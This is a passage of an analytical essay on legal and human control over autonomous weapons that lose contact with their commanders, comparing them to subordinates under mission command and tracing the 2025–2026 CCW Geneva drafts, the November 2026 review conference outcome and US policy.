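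Armies already give people authority to use force while out of contact with their commanders. In mission command, which Prussian officers developed in the nineteenth century, the commander explains the purpose and limits of an operation, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. If communication fails or the situation changes, they act on the commander's intent. A defender of autonomous weapons can argue that a munition given a defined area, a time limit and a target type is in much the same position as those subordinates.

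The comparison between a subordinate and an autonomous weapon is sound for the commander's duties. Before contact ends, the commander has to think through the mission, set boundaries and decide whether the subordinate or weapon is fit for the mission. An officer who sends an untrained patrol into a town is at fault for much the same reason as one who uses an untested munition.

The comparison between a patrol and a munition fails over the duty to cancel an attack. A lieutenant on patrol who sees the bus can call off the attack without asking anyone, so the person with the duty is there to perform it. After a munition is launched, the duty stays with people who may be unable to perform it.

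The lieutenant also understands what the attack is for. If the commander wanted the radar destroyed so that aircraft could pass safely that night, and they have already passed, the lieutenant can see that killing people to destroy it would achieve little. The munition has only a target profile, so it cannot make that judgment. Designers could give newer AI software a written statement of the commander's intent, and the software might apply it sensibly in many cases. Testers would then have to show that it does so in situations nobody had listed.

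A court can also try the lieutenant. Commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but this kind of liability does not fit a weapon, because a weapon commits no crime. The court has to base the commander's guilt on the launch itself.

People out of contact can fail badly too. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant on the Philippine island of Lubang, kept fighting until 1974 because he dismissed news of Japan's surrender as enemy tricks. He stopped only when his former commander travelled to the island and cancelled his orders. He and his companions had killed a number of islanders, and the Philippine president pardoned him. Mission command did not prevent those deaths, but there was a person who could be held responsible for them.

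### The Geneva draft of December 2025

The December draft came closer than any existing treaty to setting rules for a weapon that nobody can reach. Delegates had agreed to its wording only provisionally, and none of it was final until they agreed on the whole text. The draft would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law requires. It also listed control measures that states "should" take, which is weaker than requiring them.

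| Measure in the December draft | Effect on the munition after minute 12 |
|---|---|
| Limit target types, duration and geographical scope | The limits still apply |
| Limit the number of engagements | Automatic, since the munition can attack only once |
| Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without a person | It cannot enlarge its own square |
| Timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | Only a built-in mechanism can still work |
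| Keep to a defined perimeter and attack only military objects | The limits still apply |

Because the measure says "and/or", a weapon needs only a way for people to deactivate it in time or a mechanism that works without them, whereas "and" would require both. A weapon with a radio link and no timer therefore meets the measure, although an enemy can jam the link a minute after launch. A munition with no radio also meets it if it destroys itself at minute 60, which does not protect the people on the bus at minute 42.

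The draft added that states must be able to investigate incidents that may have been unlawful. This requirement would be of little use for a weapon out of communication without records, a problem that later drafts tried to address.

### What survived until September 2026

The ICRC says the July 2026 draft report contained a paragraph requiring autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. By then, the draft no longer contained the restriction to objects that are military by nature.

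In the last week of talks, the chair suggested further changes that omitted the number of engagements, and Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC were among those who asked for it to be restored. Norway said that limiting engagements before someone reauthorises the weapon was a very practical way to keep it in line with the commander's intent. The omission would matter for a drone carrying six missiles, but not for a munition that can attack only once. According to a United Nations transcript, Chile complained on 3 September that a revised draft no longer treated explainability equally with the other three properties.

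The group adopted its final report by consensus at a session that ran from 4 September into the early hours of the next day. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. According to Human Rights Watch, the report defines autonomous weapons, affirms that human control and judgment are necessary to comply with the law, and restricts systems that cannot comply. It no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development, or ethical considerations. It refers only to international humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts referred to international law more broadly.

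What happened to the individual control measures is less clear. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting a week later, the chair says that the report specifies how people exercise control and judgment and includes "relevant measures". Turkey commented on a measure on mission parameters on the last day, so that measure was apparently still there. Limits on duration and area were in the chair's suggestions that week and probably survived. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement from 1 September, urged states to keep these limits and the ability to deactivate the weapon, and the organisation's later list of what was lost mentions neither. This evidence is indirect and does not show whether the wording on deactivation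 and self-destruction stayed the same or whether the limit on engagements returned.

Removing predictability may change less than it seems to. Nobody can anticipate the effects of an unpredictable weapon, so a ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate has much the same result. The chair also said the report requires that people can understand a weapon's expected effects in different circumstances.

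Traceability has no obvious substitute. It would have supported a demand for records of what the weapon detected and why it attacked, which are most useful when no one could monitor the weapon. Without these records, a state can accept responsibility in principle but be unable to establish what it is responsible for.

According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said before the adoption that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that the text allows autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. On this interpretation, the munition may keep searching after minute 12. Even Norway and Pakistan had accepted that control need not be constant and direct, so the remaining dispute is over what people must be able to do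 when circumstances change.

### Two more years of talks

By September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch. They included 70 of the 128 CCW parties, a majority. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners asked the CCW's November review conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Austria had warned at the preparatory meeting that another discussion-only mandate would resolve nothing. It argues for a treaty partly on the grounds that separate national interpretations could undermine the law, and the debate over care and capacity suggests that this concern is reasonable.

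Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It told the same meeting that existing law fully applies, that human control is important for complying with it, and that each state should decide what form that control takes. It also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. That may be true of some weapons in some settings, but leaving the form of control to each state would let an army decide that limits set before launch are always enough.

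American delegates wanted the text to state existing law accurately and to mark clearly whatever went beyond it, according to a United Nations transcript from 3 September. Other delegations said the United States had also proposed that people could give effect to their judgment through direct or indirect control, including measures before use, and that they should assess the circumstances in good faith on the information reasonably available. This standard for assessment would protect a commander from blame based on hindsight, but it would also make it important to establish how much information the commander was required to gather before deciding.

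The conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. According to Anews, the expert group will develop an instrument over two years and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement.

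The UN's disarmament chief called the result a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The CCW decides by consensus, so the majority that wants a treaty cannot adopt one there if a single state objects. For at least two years, a commander whose munition loses contact will therefore have to rely on existing law and national policy.

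### American policy at the end of 2026

US policy is moving towards more autonomy, as the targeting doctrine of April 2026 shows. However, the 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons remains the published policy because the update that the White House ordered is overdue. The directive requires those who authorise, direct or operate the weapons to follow the law of war, but leaves open whether a weapon that loses its communication link must stop attacking.

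The American and Geneva definitions also differ in a way that matters when a weapon loses its link. The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what its designers intended. On the last day in Geneva, the chair recorded that the group's definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its designers' intent. If a drone can select its own targets after losing its link, although nobody intended it to, it is an autonomous weapon under the Geneva definition but may still be semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's.
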